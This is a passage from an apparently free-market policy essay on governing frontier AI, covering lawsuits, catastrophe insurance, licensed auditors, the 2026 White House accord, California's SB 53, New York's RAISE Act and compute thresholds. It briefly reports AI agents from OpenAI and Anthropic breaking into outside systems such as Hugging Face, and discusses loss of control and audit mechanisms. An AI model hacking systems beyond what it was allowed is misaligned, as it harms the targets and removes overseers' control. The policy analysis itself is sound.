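Still, a court has some advantages over an agency. It must hear both sides in public and explain its decision, and the loser can appeal. Libertarians also have less reason to object to a lawsuit when the defendant's agents have already broken into other people's computers, because that is an actual trespass. Rothbard would have approved of suing Altman personally if Altman had been responsible for it.

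Florida's lawyers called their request for an injunction rare because the defendants had publicly endorsed it: "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast." This overstates Altman's position, because he wanted governments to coordinate a slower pace across the industry, and an order from a Florida court would bind only OpenAI. The company replied that it wanted policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company". According to Walker and Lotz, it had just paused training on its most capable models until it had better safeguards. An injunction could stop OpenAI from reversing that decision, but its competitors would remain free to continue.

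## Can insurers and private auditors replace a regulator?

Free-market writers have their own reason to like the compulsory insurance that Weil and Hanson support. An insurer that would have to pay for a disaster has an incentive to prevent it, so it may do much of a regulator's work without a regulator's powers.

### How an insurer regulates

An insurer sets a client's premium by estimating how likely the client is to cause a loss and how large the loss would be. It can set safety conditions, send inspectors to check them, and refuse to pay if the client broke them. If the client stays careless, the insurer can raise the premium or withdraw coverage. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, adds that insurers sometimes pay for safety research or lobby for stricter rules on their clients.

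Insurance can also make clients less careful because somebody else will pay for their mistakes, a problem economists call moral hazard. Trout argues that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's efforts to prevent it outweigh moral hazard. He expects insurance to work best for catastrophes that hurt people other than a company's customers, since customers already punish a company whose product hurts them. Managers who stay in a job for a few years also gain little by preventing a disaster that may be decades away, but they notice a premium due this year.

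Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance, though he says the company did not fund the research. He acknowledges that some insurers have underpriced risks to win customers and others have encouraged clients to tick boxes or hide information.

An insurer needs a record of past losses to set a sound price. Car insurers have millions of accidents to learn from, but there has never been an AI catastrophe.

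An insurer also needs its clients' losses to be mostly independent. Suppose a million drivers each have a 5 percent chance of a $10,000 accident in a given year. The insurer will pay out very close to $500 million every year. Now suppose a million businesses use the same AI model, and each year there is a 5 percent chance that a flaw in it costs every one of them $10,000. The average annual payout is still $500 million, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $10 billion in a bad one. Since so many businesses rely on the same few models, AI losses could easily follow the second pattern.

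Finally, an insurer needs to know the most it could owe. It can write a limit into the policy, but then victims get nothing for damage above the limit. Reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, have less than $1 trillion of capital worldwide, so they could not cover the $5 trillion cyberattack in Dean Ball's example. Trout notes that European insurers must hold enough capital to survive a year's foreseeable risks with 99.5 percent confidence. That rule makes them plan for the worst year in 200, so it does little to prepare them for a disaster expected once in 10,000 years.

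### Apocalypse insurance

Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, argues that libertarian principles already require developers to pay for the risks they impose. Libertarians agree that people have no right to injure others, and many think a factory owner should pay when his lead dust poisons a child. Soares thinks a developer who risks strangers' lives, keeps the profits and cannot cover the losses is committing a kind of theft. He considers limited liability, which protects shareholders from a company's debts, a subsidy for such risk-taking.

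Ordinary insurance would not help with extinction. Nobody would be left to make a claim, so an insurer would sell the cover cheaply. Soares's "apocalypse insurance" would therefore require the developer to immediately pay everyone it put at risk, with the amount depending on how dangerous its conduct was.

Suppose a developer creates a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing 330 million people, roughly the population of the United States. The expected toll is 33,000 deaths a year. If each life is valued at $10 million, a little less than the figure American agencies use, the premium comes to $330 billion a year, or $1,000 for each person at risk.

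No AI company could pay that premium for long. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from investors, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. The annual premium would be 11 times that $30 billion, and would exceed the company's entire valuation in a little over four years. At this level of risk the premium is in effect a ban, but it falls as the risk falls. A developer that reduced the chance to one in a million would owe $3.3 billion a year, or $10 a person, which the largest companies could probably afford.

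The premium could also stop a project whose total benefits exceed its costs. Tyler Cowen forecasts that AI will add half a percentage point a year to economic growth. In a $30 trillion economy, the yearly gain would pass $330 billion by the third year. But the developer would capture only part of that gain, so it might not be able to pay the premium.

Choosing the probability is harder, as it is with Weil's punitive damages. If Christiano's 4 percent risk of losing control within a year were the chance of killing 330 million people, the premium would be $132 trillion, more than the whole world produces in a year. A skeptic might put the chance at one in a billion, which would make the premium $3.3 million. Insurers ordinarily try to be accurate because they lose money when they guess too low, but an insurer that underestimated the chance of extinction would never have to pay a claim. Soares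 suggests that prediction markets, where people bet on future events, could help people recognize the danger. They have the same weakness, because a trader who correctly bets on extinction cannot collect. Officials would probably end up setting the figure, and public choice economists would distrust them as much as any other regulator.

Soares treats the payment as a trade, which implies that people may refuse it. Out of 330 million people, some would turn down $1,000 and a few would turn down any sum. If a single refusal can stop the developer, the scheme amounts to a ban. If government sets the price and overrides those who refuse, the scheme becomes the kind of forced sale that Nozick objected to.

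Soares does not expect any country to adopt the scheme, and he advocates a global shutdown of AI enforced by states. His argument shows that a libertarian can demand payment for imposed risk without giving up his principles, but it doesn't provide a practical way to collect that payment.

### What nuclear power did instead

In 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act because insurers would not cover the full cost of a reactor disaster, and utilities would not build reactors without cover. Owners must now buy $500 million of private insurance for each large power plant site. If an accident does more damage than that, every reactor owner in the country must contribute, up to about $158 million per reactor. An inflation adjustment in 2023 raised the maximum total of these contributions to about $15 billion for some 95 reactors, though *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) puts it at about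 $13 billion.

The law caps the industry's liability at the total of the two layers, roughly $15.5 billion. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* says the government pays for any damage beyond that, but the statute commits Congress only to review the disaster and take whatever action it finds necessary.

The shared layer gives every owner a financial reason to care how the others run their plants. But libertarians, including writers for the Cato Institute, have attacked the cap since the 1980s as a subsidy that lets the industry ignore its largest risk. Compensation after the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan has come to several times the American cap, which supports their complaint. The worst American accident, at Three Mile Island in 1979, cost insurers only about $71 million, so the shared layer has never been used.

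A similar scheme for AI would have to be much larger. If the six companies that signed the White House accord shared a $5 trillion loss equally, each would owe more than $800 billion. AI models are also harder to inspect than reactors, because developers change them often and can run copies anywhere.

Nuclear insurance did not replace the nuclear regulator, either. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses and inspects every commercial reactor, and the insurers' inspections supplement its own. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, recommends the nuclear model for AI but does not claim that it could fully substitute for regulation. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) concludes from nuclear power that private insurance alone cannot deal with catastrophic losses.

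Some writers therefore want government to back the insurers. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) proposes making government the insurer of last resort. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* favors a layered scheme in which private companies bear the first losses and government covers the rest. It argues that promising this cover in advance would keep insurers from suddenly withdrawing and let government demand something in return. Government could also give insurers test results on weapons and hacking that no private evaluator could produce.

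The best free-market argument for a public backstop is that even without one, the government would probably rescue victims, and perhaps the developer, after a real catastrophe. A developer that expects a free rescue has less reason to be careful, so it is better to charge for the rescue beforehand. But politicians are under pressure to charge too little, and AI developers would lobby for a discount. The federal flood insurance program has set many premiums too low for the risk for decades, and it owes the Treasury more than $20 billion even after Congress canceled $16 billion of its debt in 2017.

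### What insurers did in 2026

American insurers spent much of 2026 trying to avoid AI risk. In January, new standard forms became available that let them exclude generative AI from general liability policies. In August, *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) described insurers as preparing to use exclusions. By November, exclusions were spreading through general liability policies and policies that cover professional mistakes, according to *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026).

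Many other policies don't mention AI. Rosanes (2026) warned in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* that this silence could lead to disputes over claims, and Lyons (2026) predicts in *Arising Out of AI?* that the new exclusions will also cause disputes. According to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*, some British insurers have started to state that they cover AI, while American insurers remain focused on exclusions.

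Erin Kenneally, whose company wants to supply insurers with evidence for pricing AI, says insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding cover for it. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) also reports that standard cybersecurity controls did not help in 92 percent of AI incidents, so insurers cannot just reuse their existing checklists. Kenneally fears that insurers will repeat the mistakes they made with ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. Cyber insurers sold cheap cover for years and required basic precautions, such as two-step logins, only after a wave of claims around 2020. Insurance can improve safety this way if the early losses are small enough to learn from.

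Specialist firms do sell new AI policies, but these pay out at most about $50 million, one hundred-thousandth of the damage in Ball's example. The largest developers have trouble buying enough cover even for ordinary lawsuits. Anthropic disclosed in its IPO filing that insurance had not fully paid for a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. It also warned that a catastrophic incident could exceed what insurers can cover (Sellers 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*).

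Defenders of markets can fairly argue that exclusions are a normal first step. Once insurers exclude a new risk that general policies had covered unintentionally, they can sell separate cover at a price that reflects it, as they eventually did with cyberattacks. Most of the new exclusions also concern businesses that use AI, for example to screen job applicants, and provide little evidence about the chance of a catastrophe.

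But withdrawing cover restrains a developer only if the developer needs it to operate. The law requires drivers to have insurance, so a driver whom every insurer rejects has to stop driving, whereas a developer that cannot get catastrophe cover can still release its model.

Trout would therefore make insurance compulsory, but only for a few major developers and only for catastrophes. He wants a single specialized insurer, ideally a mutual, which is owned by its policyholders. Developers in a mutual would watch each other closely, since all of them would pay for one member's disaster. He would bar a developer from relying solely on an insurer it owns, because only the developer's own money would then be at stake.

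This arrangement should alarm public choice economists. If nobody may build a frontier model without insurance, and the leading developers own the only insurer, they can keep out a new rival by quoting it a premium it can't afford. Lawmakers could require the insurer to cover every qualified applicant at published rates, but someone would then have to supervise those rates.

### Ball's licensed auditors

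Before he joined the Trump administration, Dean Ball proposed in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that a government commission should license several private bodies to write safety standards for AI developers. A developer could choose one of these bodies, meet its standards and submit to a private audit every year. In return, victims could not sue the developer for harm that other people caused by misusing its models.

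Ball compares AI to the telephone network and the power grid. Victims of telephone fraud cannot sue the telephone company. The analogy supports some protection for developers, but an AI model, unlike a telephone company, can help a criminal plan the crime. Ball would still let victims sue a developer that was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or whose model escaped during internal use.

Ball wants several private bodies so that they can compete on cost and try different methods, such as using AI agents to monitor developers. The commission would judge their technical competence and could revoke their licenses, but it would have no broad power to write rules. This would limit the political interference he fears from an agency, though a president who appointed some commissioners would still have influence over them.

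Competition also creates the plan's main danger. A developer would naturally prefer the auditor that asks the fewest questions, and an auditor that needs its fees has a reason to be lenient. Before the 2008 financial crisis, officially recognized credit rating agencies gave top ratings to mortgage investments that later collapsed. The banks selling those investments had chosen and paid the agencies.

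Ball's answer is to let the commission revoke the license of an auditor that negligently lets a developer cause serious harm. All the auditor's other clients would then lose their legal protection too, so careful developers would have a reason to avoid a lax auditor. But this safeguard becomes harder to use as an auditor gains clients. After the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, only four large firms remained, and prosecutors settled with one of them, KPMG, in 2005 partly because they feared losing another. A commission might similarly hesitate to revoke a license if doing so would expose half the AI industry to lawsuits.

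Ball takes the danger of a misuse catastrophe most seriously, yet his full proposal would protect a certified developer even from lawsuits over such a catastrophe. He also offers a variation that would reduce or remove this protection for larger disasters, such as those causing more than $500 million in property damage. The variation is better because it protects developers from suits over ordinary misuse but leaves them some reason to spend money on preventing a catastrophe.

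Trout thinks proposals like Ball's recreate what insurance, a mature industry with experienced firms, already provides. He has a point about incentives, because an insurer that approves a dangerous developer may have to pay for the damage, while Ball's auditor would lose its license and future fees. Ball's proposal could combine the two ideas by requiring auditors to post a large bond or insure the developers they certify. But Ball's auditors could start work before anyone knew how to price insurance against a catastrophe.

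California considered a version of the plan in 2025. Senator Jerry McNerney, a Democrat, introduced SB 813 with support from Fathom, a nonprofit where Ball was then a fellow. The original bill would have let the state attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and given certified developers a defense against lawsuits for injury and property damage. It did not pass that year. A single elected attorney general would be easier for voters to hold responsible than Ball's commission, but more tempted to use the power for publicity.

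### The White House accord

The voluntary accord that President Trump and six companies signed on September 29, 2026 is a live test of private auditing, without Ball's licenses or an insurer's money. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

- Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it is aligned, during both training and deployment.
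- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that problems get fixed.

The controls should cover biological and chemical dangers and models that break into other systems on their own. This makes the accord broader than Trump's June order, whose tests dealt only with hacking, but it is much weaker than Ball's plan. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) found no mention of consequences for a company that breaks its promise, and reported that companies apparently may choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private.

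Trump called the accord "morally binding." David Sacks said it showed the companies "accepting responsibility," while Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start," according to Basu. On the right, The Patriot Post's *Will 'Self-Policing' Be Sufficient for 'Super Intelligence'?* (2026) noted that the accord has no legal force. A company that publicly promised audits and then skipped them could still give regulators a case, because federal law forbids businesses to deceive consumers or investors.

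An internal team is not enough, as news from the day of the signing showed. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An outside auditor could have taken such warnings to the board, but only if the company had let the auditor see them.

On December 3, the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed that each company would form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by December 31, 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027. The commitment on board committees is weaker. According to the Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies "will aim to have" them meet by the same day. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will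 hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

The auditors may thus start work a month before there are any minimum standards to check. They can use that month to learn how a company operates, but they also need a common standard to audit against. A financial auditor compares a company's accounts with rules that the company did not write. If each AI developer sets its own minimum, a clean audit at one may mean much less than a clean audit at another. The signatories did agree to meet regularly to develop shared standards. Free-market economists have been suspicious of such meetings since Adam Smith, who warned in 1776 that when people in the same trade meet, they tend to end up conspiring against the public.

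The task force could push for tougher standards, but that may not be its priority. *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026), an Agence France-Presse report in Deccan Chronicle, says the task force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. The accord states that its measures may eventually become law.

The main test of these arrangements will come when an auditor objects to something a company badly wants to do. An insurer could cancel the company's cover, and one of Ball's licensed bodies could take away the company's legal protection. Under the accord, the auditor can complain to the board committee, but the published terms don't stop the company from releasing the model anyway and hiring a different auditor the next year.

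## Can developers be made to disclose their risks?

Companies that signed the White House accord can apparently keep their auditors' findings private. A disclosure law would make them publish some of what they know about their models' dangers but would still let them build and release what they like.

Many free-market writers find disclosure rules the least objectionable kind of regulation. A developer knows far more about its model than its customers, its insurers or a court do, and markets work badly when one side has most of the information. The economist George Akerlof showed in 1970 how this can ruin a market for used cars. Buyers who can't tell a good car from a bad one will pay only an average price, so owners of good cars stop selling. If developers publish their test results, other people can use them as they see fit, and no official has to decide which models are safe. Most libertarians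 also accept laws against fraud, and a law against lying about a model's dangers comes close to being one.

Some free-market economists doubt that even disclosure needs to be required by law. In 1964 George Stigler compared new stock issues from before and after Congress required companies to publish their finances, and found that investors did about as well on average without the requirement. Disclosure to customers is also a weak defense against catastrophe. A bank choosing a model cares whether it works for the bank, not whether a stranger could use it to make a pathogen. Published information reduces that risk only if it changes what insurers, courts, lawmakers or other engineers do.

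### What California requires

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 29, 2025, was the first American law written specifically for frontier AI safety. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Its main duties fall on developers that have trained such a model and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers have lighter duties.

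California's *SB 53* (2025) requires a large developer to publish a safety framework, follow it, and review it every year. The framework explains how the company decides that a model has become dangerous, what it does then, how it protects the model from theft, and whether outsiders check its work. When the company releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a report that summarizes its assessment of catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that helps with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. The company must separately send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models it uses only internally.

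Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to that office, or 24 hours to alert the authorities if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million for each violation. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million in less than an hour, so bad publicity would hurt it more than the fine.

The law also forbids developers to punish certain employees who report a catastrophic danger. Such reports matter because a company's engineers may know about a problem long before its directors do. But Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments limited this protection to employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who found the same danger would have to rely on the state's general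 whistleblower law.

The law's first major test exposed a larger gap, because SB 53 counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and the state said that the attack did not meet the threshold for a report, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, told Pho that Governor Newsom should have signed his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. That bill would have required a report within 72 hours of any incident that demonstrably raised the risk of a catastrophe, whether or not it hurt anyone. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that European law required a report of the Hugging Face attack but might not require reports of future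 incidents.

Near misses are the incidents most worth reporting, because people can learn from them before a disaster happens. Aviation has a reporting system that should appeal to libertarians. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports of near misses, and a pilot who promptly reports his own unintentional violation usually escapes a penalty. An AI law could similarly protect a company from fines for what it reports and still let victims sue.

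### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was stricter when the legislature passed it in June 2025. That version would have forbidden a developer to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Officials enforcing the ban would have had to judge which models were safe enough, much as a licensing agency does. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on condition that lawmakers amend it, and on March 27, 2026, she signed the final version, which doesn't include the ban. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the final law as closely tracking California's.

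| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Main duties fall on | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | The same |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Agency | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
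| Whistleblowers | Protects some safety staff | Adds no protection |

New York's shorter, three-day deadline is useful if a report can help other companies defend themselves, since an AI agent can do a lot in 15 days. But a company that has to report that quickly may not yet know what happened, so officials will need to accept corrections.

The two agencies also differ in power. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley, says the new office can write rules. A public choice economist would watch that office closely, because rules on what reports must contain can expand to cover what companies must do.

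### Support and opposition on the right

In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. Dean Ball had opposed SB 1047, but he wrote on his blog in August 2025 that SB 53's drafters had shown "respect for technical reality" and some legislative restraint. He later advised the project behind *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to carry out SB 53. According to the report, lawmakers who act too early may lock in bad rules, while those who wait may leave people exposed. SB 53 tries to solve this problem by first making companies produce evidence that can inform later rules. This is close to the reasoning Rishi Sunak gave for Britain's institute, and a follower of Hayek could accept much of it.

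The tech right was hostile. In October 2025, a few weeks after Anthropic endorsed SB 53, David Sacks accused the company on X of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a frenzy of state regulation. The first target of the tech right's spending network, Leading the Future, was Alex Bores, the Democratic assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress.

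Patrick McLaughlin, an economist at the Hoover Institution, worries about the cumulative burden of state AI rules. In *The Regulatory State(s)*, a Hoover podcast of October 2026, he compares 50 sets of them to the tollbooths that slowed shipping on the Rhine in medieval Germany. A single national disclosure law would answer this objection. New York's law already allows for federal rules, which the new office may accept as an alternative standard for incident reports, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

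Some evidence supports opponents who suspect that disclosure is a first step toward control. On November 18, 2026, less than 14 months after Governor Newsom signed SB 53, his office announced next steps on "mandatory safety standards and oversight" (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). But AI agents had broken into several companies in the meantime, so California may have been responding to what it learned. People who support disclosure as a way to gather evidence have to expect lawmakers to act on that evidence sometimes.

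### Is a forced safety report forced speech?

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. In 1943 the Supreme Court ruled that a public school could not force children to salute the flag. Yet food companies must list their ingredients, and few people think this violates the companies' freedom of conscience. Courts therefore have to distinguish between forcing someone to express an opinion and requiring them to disclose a fact about a product.

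Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, set out the three standards that judges use:

- Strict scrutiny is the default when a law dictates what someone must say. The government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and it usually loses.
- Intermediate scrutiny applies to commercial speech, such as advertising, and comes from the *Central Hudson* case of 1980. The law must directly advance a substantial interest and restrict no more speech than necessary.
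- The mildest standard comes from *Zauderer*, a 1985 case about a lawyer who advertised that clients who lost would owe no fees but didn't mention that they might owe court costs. Government may require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information if the requirement is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome.

Until 2018, courts applied their mildest test to most factual disclosure laws and upheld them. That year, the Supreme Court struck down a California law that required crisis pregnancy centers to post notices about their services, reasoning that the notices concerned abortion, a controversial topic. Businesses have since argued that many other topics are controversial too. In 2019, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, upheld a city's warning about cell phone radiation. But courts have blocked cancer warnings about the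 weedkiller glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the risk.

Elon Musk's company xAI brought the first important AI case. It challenged AB 2013, a separate California law that requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law on March 4, 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) quotes his decision at length. Bernal thought the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people compare products, but he applied the intermediate test and warned that xAI might still win as the case develops. xAI has appealed to the Ninth Circuit. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech group at Columbia University, has asked the court to apply a more relaxed standard, arguing that accurate information about products helps people make their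 own decisions.

Parts of SB 53 would probably survive even a demanding test. A report that an agent broke into a computer network states a fact. A safety framework describes the company's own policy, and the Ninth Circuit has suggested that a state may require social media companies to disclose their existing policies. The summaries of catastrophic risk are more vulnerable. In 2024 the same court blocked a law that made online services report on the dangers they posed to children, because it required businesses "to opine on" harmful content. A company could argue that SB 53 also forces it to give an opinion about a disputed danger. Its lawyers could cite President Trump's claim that AI takeover is a hoax as evidence that the subject is controversial.

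California could reply that SB 53 doesn't make any company endorse the state's view. A developer that has tested its model and thinks the risk is negligible may publish that conclusion. Lawmakers could strengthen this defense by asking companies which tests they ran and what the results were, and by making an overall judgment of the risk optional.

### Paperwork and empty reports

Sacks's charge of regulatory capture has some basis in economics. The largest developers were already publishing safety frameworks before SB 53, so a law that requires them costs those companies little and could burden a rival. But the revenue test exempts most potential rivals from the expensive requirements. If a newly covered company needed ten people at $300,000 each to comply, the $3 million cost would be 0.6 percent of the smallest covered company's revenue, which is not much of a barrier. Compliance would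 become a barrier if many states each required a different report.

A more serious complaint is that the reports may contain little information. SB 53 makes a company follow its own framework, so a company can limit its obligations by promising less. Its lawyers will prefer phrases such as "appropriate safeguards" to a number that a prosecutor could check. The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argued in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014) that mandated disclosure generally fails because people don't read documents such as mortgage forms and privacy policies, or can't use what they read. Their criticism applies less to AI safety reports, because the main readers are rival engineers, researchers and journalists, who can recognize a vague promise. But even these readers can't recover information the company left out.

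In November 2026, the AI evaluator METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which examines how far AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could share its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. This explanation is plausible, since publishing a faster way to build AI could increase the danger the report was meant to measure. But outside readers have to trust METR's conclusions without seeing much of the evidence for them.

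METR had negotiated the right to say when redactions affected its findings. SB 53 has a similar rule. A company may remove trade secrets and security details from what it publishes, but must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. This makes it harder to pass off an empty report as a complete one. The rule would work better if someone independent could read the full version. The private auditors that Ball and Trout want, in different forms, could do this.

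Voluntary disclosure has gone further than the law on some subjects. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures on how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power. A libertarian could take this as proof that companies will disclose without being forced. But a company can stop publishing such figures as soon as they become embarrassing, and its rivals don't have to publish them at all.

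### Which models, or which companies?

A disclosure law has to define whom it covers, and SB 53 and several other proposals, including Josh Hawley's testing bill, set the threshold at 10^26 operations. An advanced chip of the kind that trained many 2025 models does about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so reaching the threshold takes about 70 million chip-hours, which would cost about $140 million at $2 an hour. The Georgetown research center CSET explains that lawmakers liked this approach because computing power is easy to measure, had closely tracked what models could do, and automatically spared small developers.

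The link between computing power and ability has since weakened. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 4, 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. He attributes most of the recent growth in abilities to better algorithms. If researchers need only a third as much computing power each year as the year before to reach the same level, a model as capable as one that took 10^26 operations in 2025 will take about 10^25 in 2027, and a law with a fixed threshold will no longer cover it.

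The forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) cites a clarification that Anthropic's figure includes the later stages of training. If so, counting fine-tuning toward the threshold, as SB 53 already does, doesn't bring those models under the law. Another user replied that the company's most powerful models, Mythos and Fable, may still have exceeded the threshold. Anthropic would then remain a frontier developer and have to publish a framework, but it could release many capable models without the risk report that SB 53 requires for a frontier model.

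Ball and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan had proposed a way around this problem more than a year earlier, in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). They argue that frontier laws should cover large developers as companies, not particular models or uses. A law might apply, for instance, to any company that spends more than a set amount each year on AI research and development. They think a threshold based on a model's training soon goes out of date, and that much of the danger depends on how a company behaves as a whole, including how it guards its secrets and uses models it hasn't released. This last point gained support in 2026, when Anthropic's models broke into outside systems during the company's own security tests.

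SB 53 is already partly entity-based, since its test includes a company's revenue, but research spending would be a better measure. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up founded in 2024, raised $3 billion within a year without selling a product. A spending test would cover a company like that, which could otherwise build a very dangerous model without ever facing the law's main duties.

A spending threshold could also miss some capable developers. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained V3, the model behind its breakthrough in early 2025, with about 3 percent of the computing operations needed to reach California's threshold and far less money than its American rivals spent. A small company that copied its methods could fall below any spending threshold high enough to exempt ordinary start-ups. Libertarians may also dislike a law that treats the same act differently depending on who does it, because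 they have long held that law should consist of general rules. Ball and Ramakrishnan could answer that a rule for any company above a published spending level is general enough, and that it burdens far fewer people than rules for everyone who uses AI.

The Center for Data Innovation, a pro-technology think tank, wants Congress to direct the Commerce Department's AI testing center to define frontier models by their dangerous abilities and keep the definition up to date. This approach comes closest to measuring what people fear. But a model has to be tested before anyone knows whether it meets the definition, so a company could avoid the law by not testing. The law could solve that problem by requiring companies that spend above a threshold to test their models, and requiring a full public report on any model that meets the definition.

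## Should the states or Congress write the rules?

California and New York have passed frontier safety laws, and Congress has not. Most free-market writers and the Trump administration want a single national rule to replace state AI laws. Many Republican governors and legislators want to keep writing their own, and each side has a constitutional argument.

### Laboratories and national markets

The Tenth Amendment reserves to the states or the people every power that the Constitution does not give the federal government, and states have always used their share to protect health and safety. In 1932 Justice Louis Brandeis gave a practical reason to value this arrangement, writing that one state could serve as a laboratory and try a new policy "without risk to the rest of the country." Followers of Hayek should like the idea, since 50 legislatures will discover more than one. They may dislike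 the law Brandeis was defending in his dissent, which barred people in Oklahoma from making and selling ice without a license.

The argument for a national rule rests on the Commerce Clause, which gives Congress power over trade among the states. When David Sacks defended preemption in December 2025, he pointed out that a company may develop a model in one state, train it in another, run it in a third and deliver it over the internet to everyone. A developer that has spent billions of dollars on a model will not train a separate one for each state. It will obey the strictest state's rules everywhere or leave that state's market. No large company wants to lose California's 39 million people, so California's legislators end up making rules for Texans, who can't vote them out.

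This complaint is fair when applied to a law that dictates how a company must build its model, because every customer in the country gets the altered product. It is weaker when applied to a disclosure law like California's SB 53. People in Texas lose little when a company publishes a safety report in California, and they can also read it for free.

Adam Thierer of R Street proposed a "learning period" in 2024, during which states would hold off on new AI rules. He and Kevin Frazier, who is affiliated with Cato, later argued in Lawfare that about 1,000 pending AI bills made it urgent for Congress to act. Most of those bills were unrelated to catastrophic risk, but a start-up could still struggle to keep track of them.

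### What the Constitution already forbids

Federal law overrides state law when the two conflict. Congress can name the state laws it wants to displace, or a court can infer that Congress meant to displace them. Federal law can also set a floor, which lets states be stricter, or a ceiling, which doesn't. The Center for American Progress (2025), a left-of-center think tank, distinguishes such preemption from a moratorium, which temporarily suspends state authority without requiring a federal standard.

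Even when Congress does nothing, courts strike down some state laws for interfering with interstate trade. A state may not favor its own businesses over outsiders. A court may also reject an evenhanded law if its burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits, but businesses seldom win on that ground.

A 2023 Supreme Court case shows how much a state law can affect businesses in other states. California forbids the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, wherever the farm is. The state raises few pigs, so nearly all the cost fell on farmers elsewhere, who argued that California was regulating farms outside its borders. The Court upheld the law. Justice Neil Gorsuch, a Trump appointee, rejected the idea that a state law is invalid merely because it has large effects in other states.

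SB 53 looks easier to defend than the pork law. It treats Californian and outside developers alike, and publishing a report costs a company much less than rebuilding barns costs a farmer. Anyone who wants to get rid of such laws will therefore probably need Congress to act.

Congress's power over the states is also limited. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress cannot order state legislatures not to pass a law. A federal law that overrides state law has to regulate private parties or give them a right. A moratorium on state AI laws that sets no federal rule could therefore be challenged, although its defenders could argue that it gives companies a right to operate free of those laws.

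### Harm that crosses state lines

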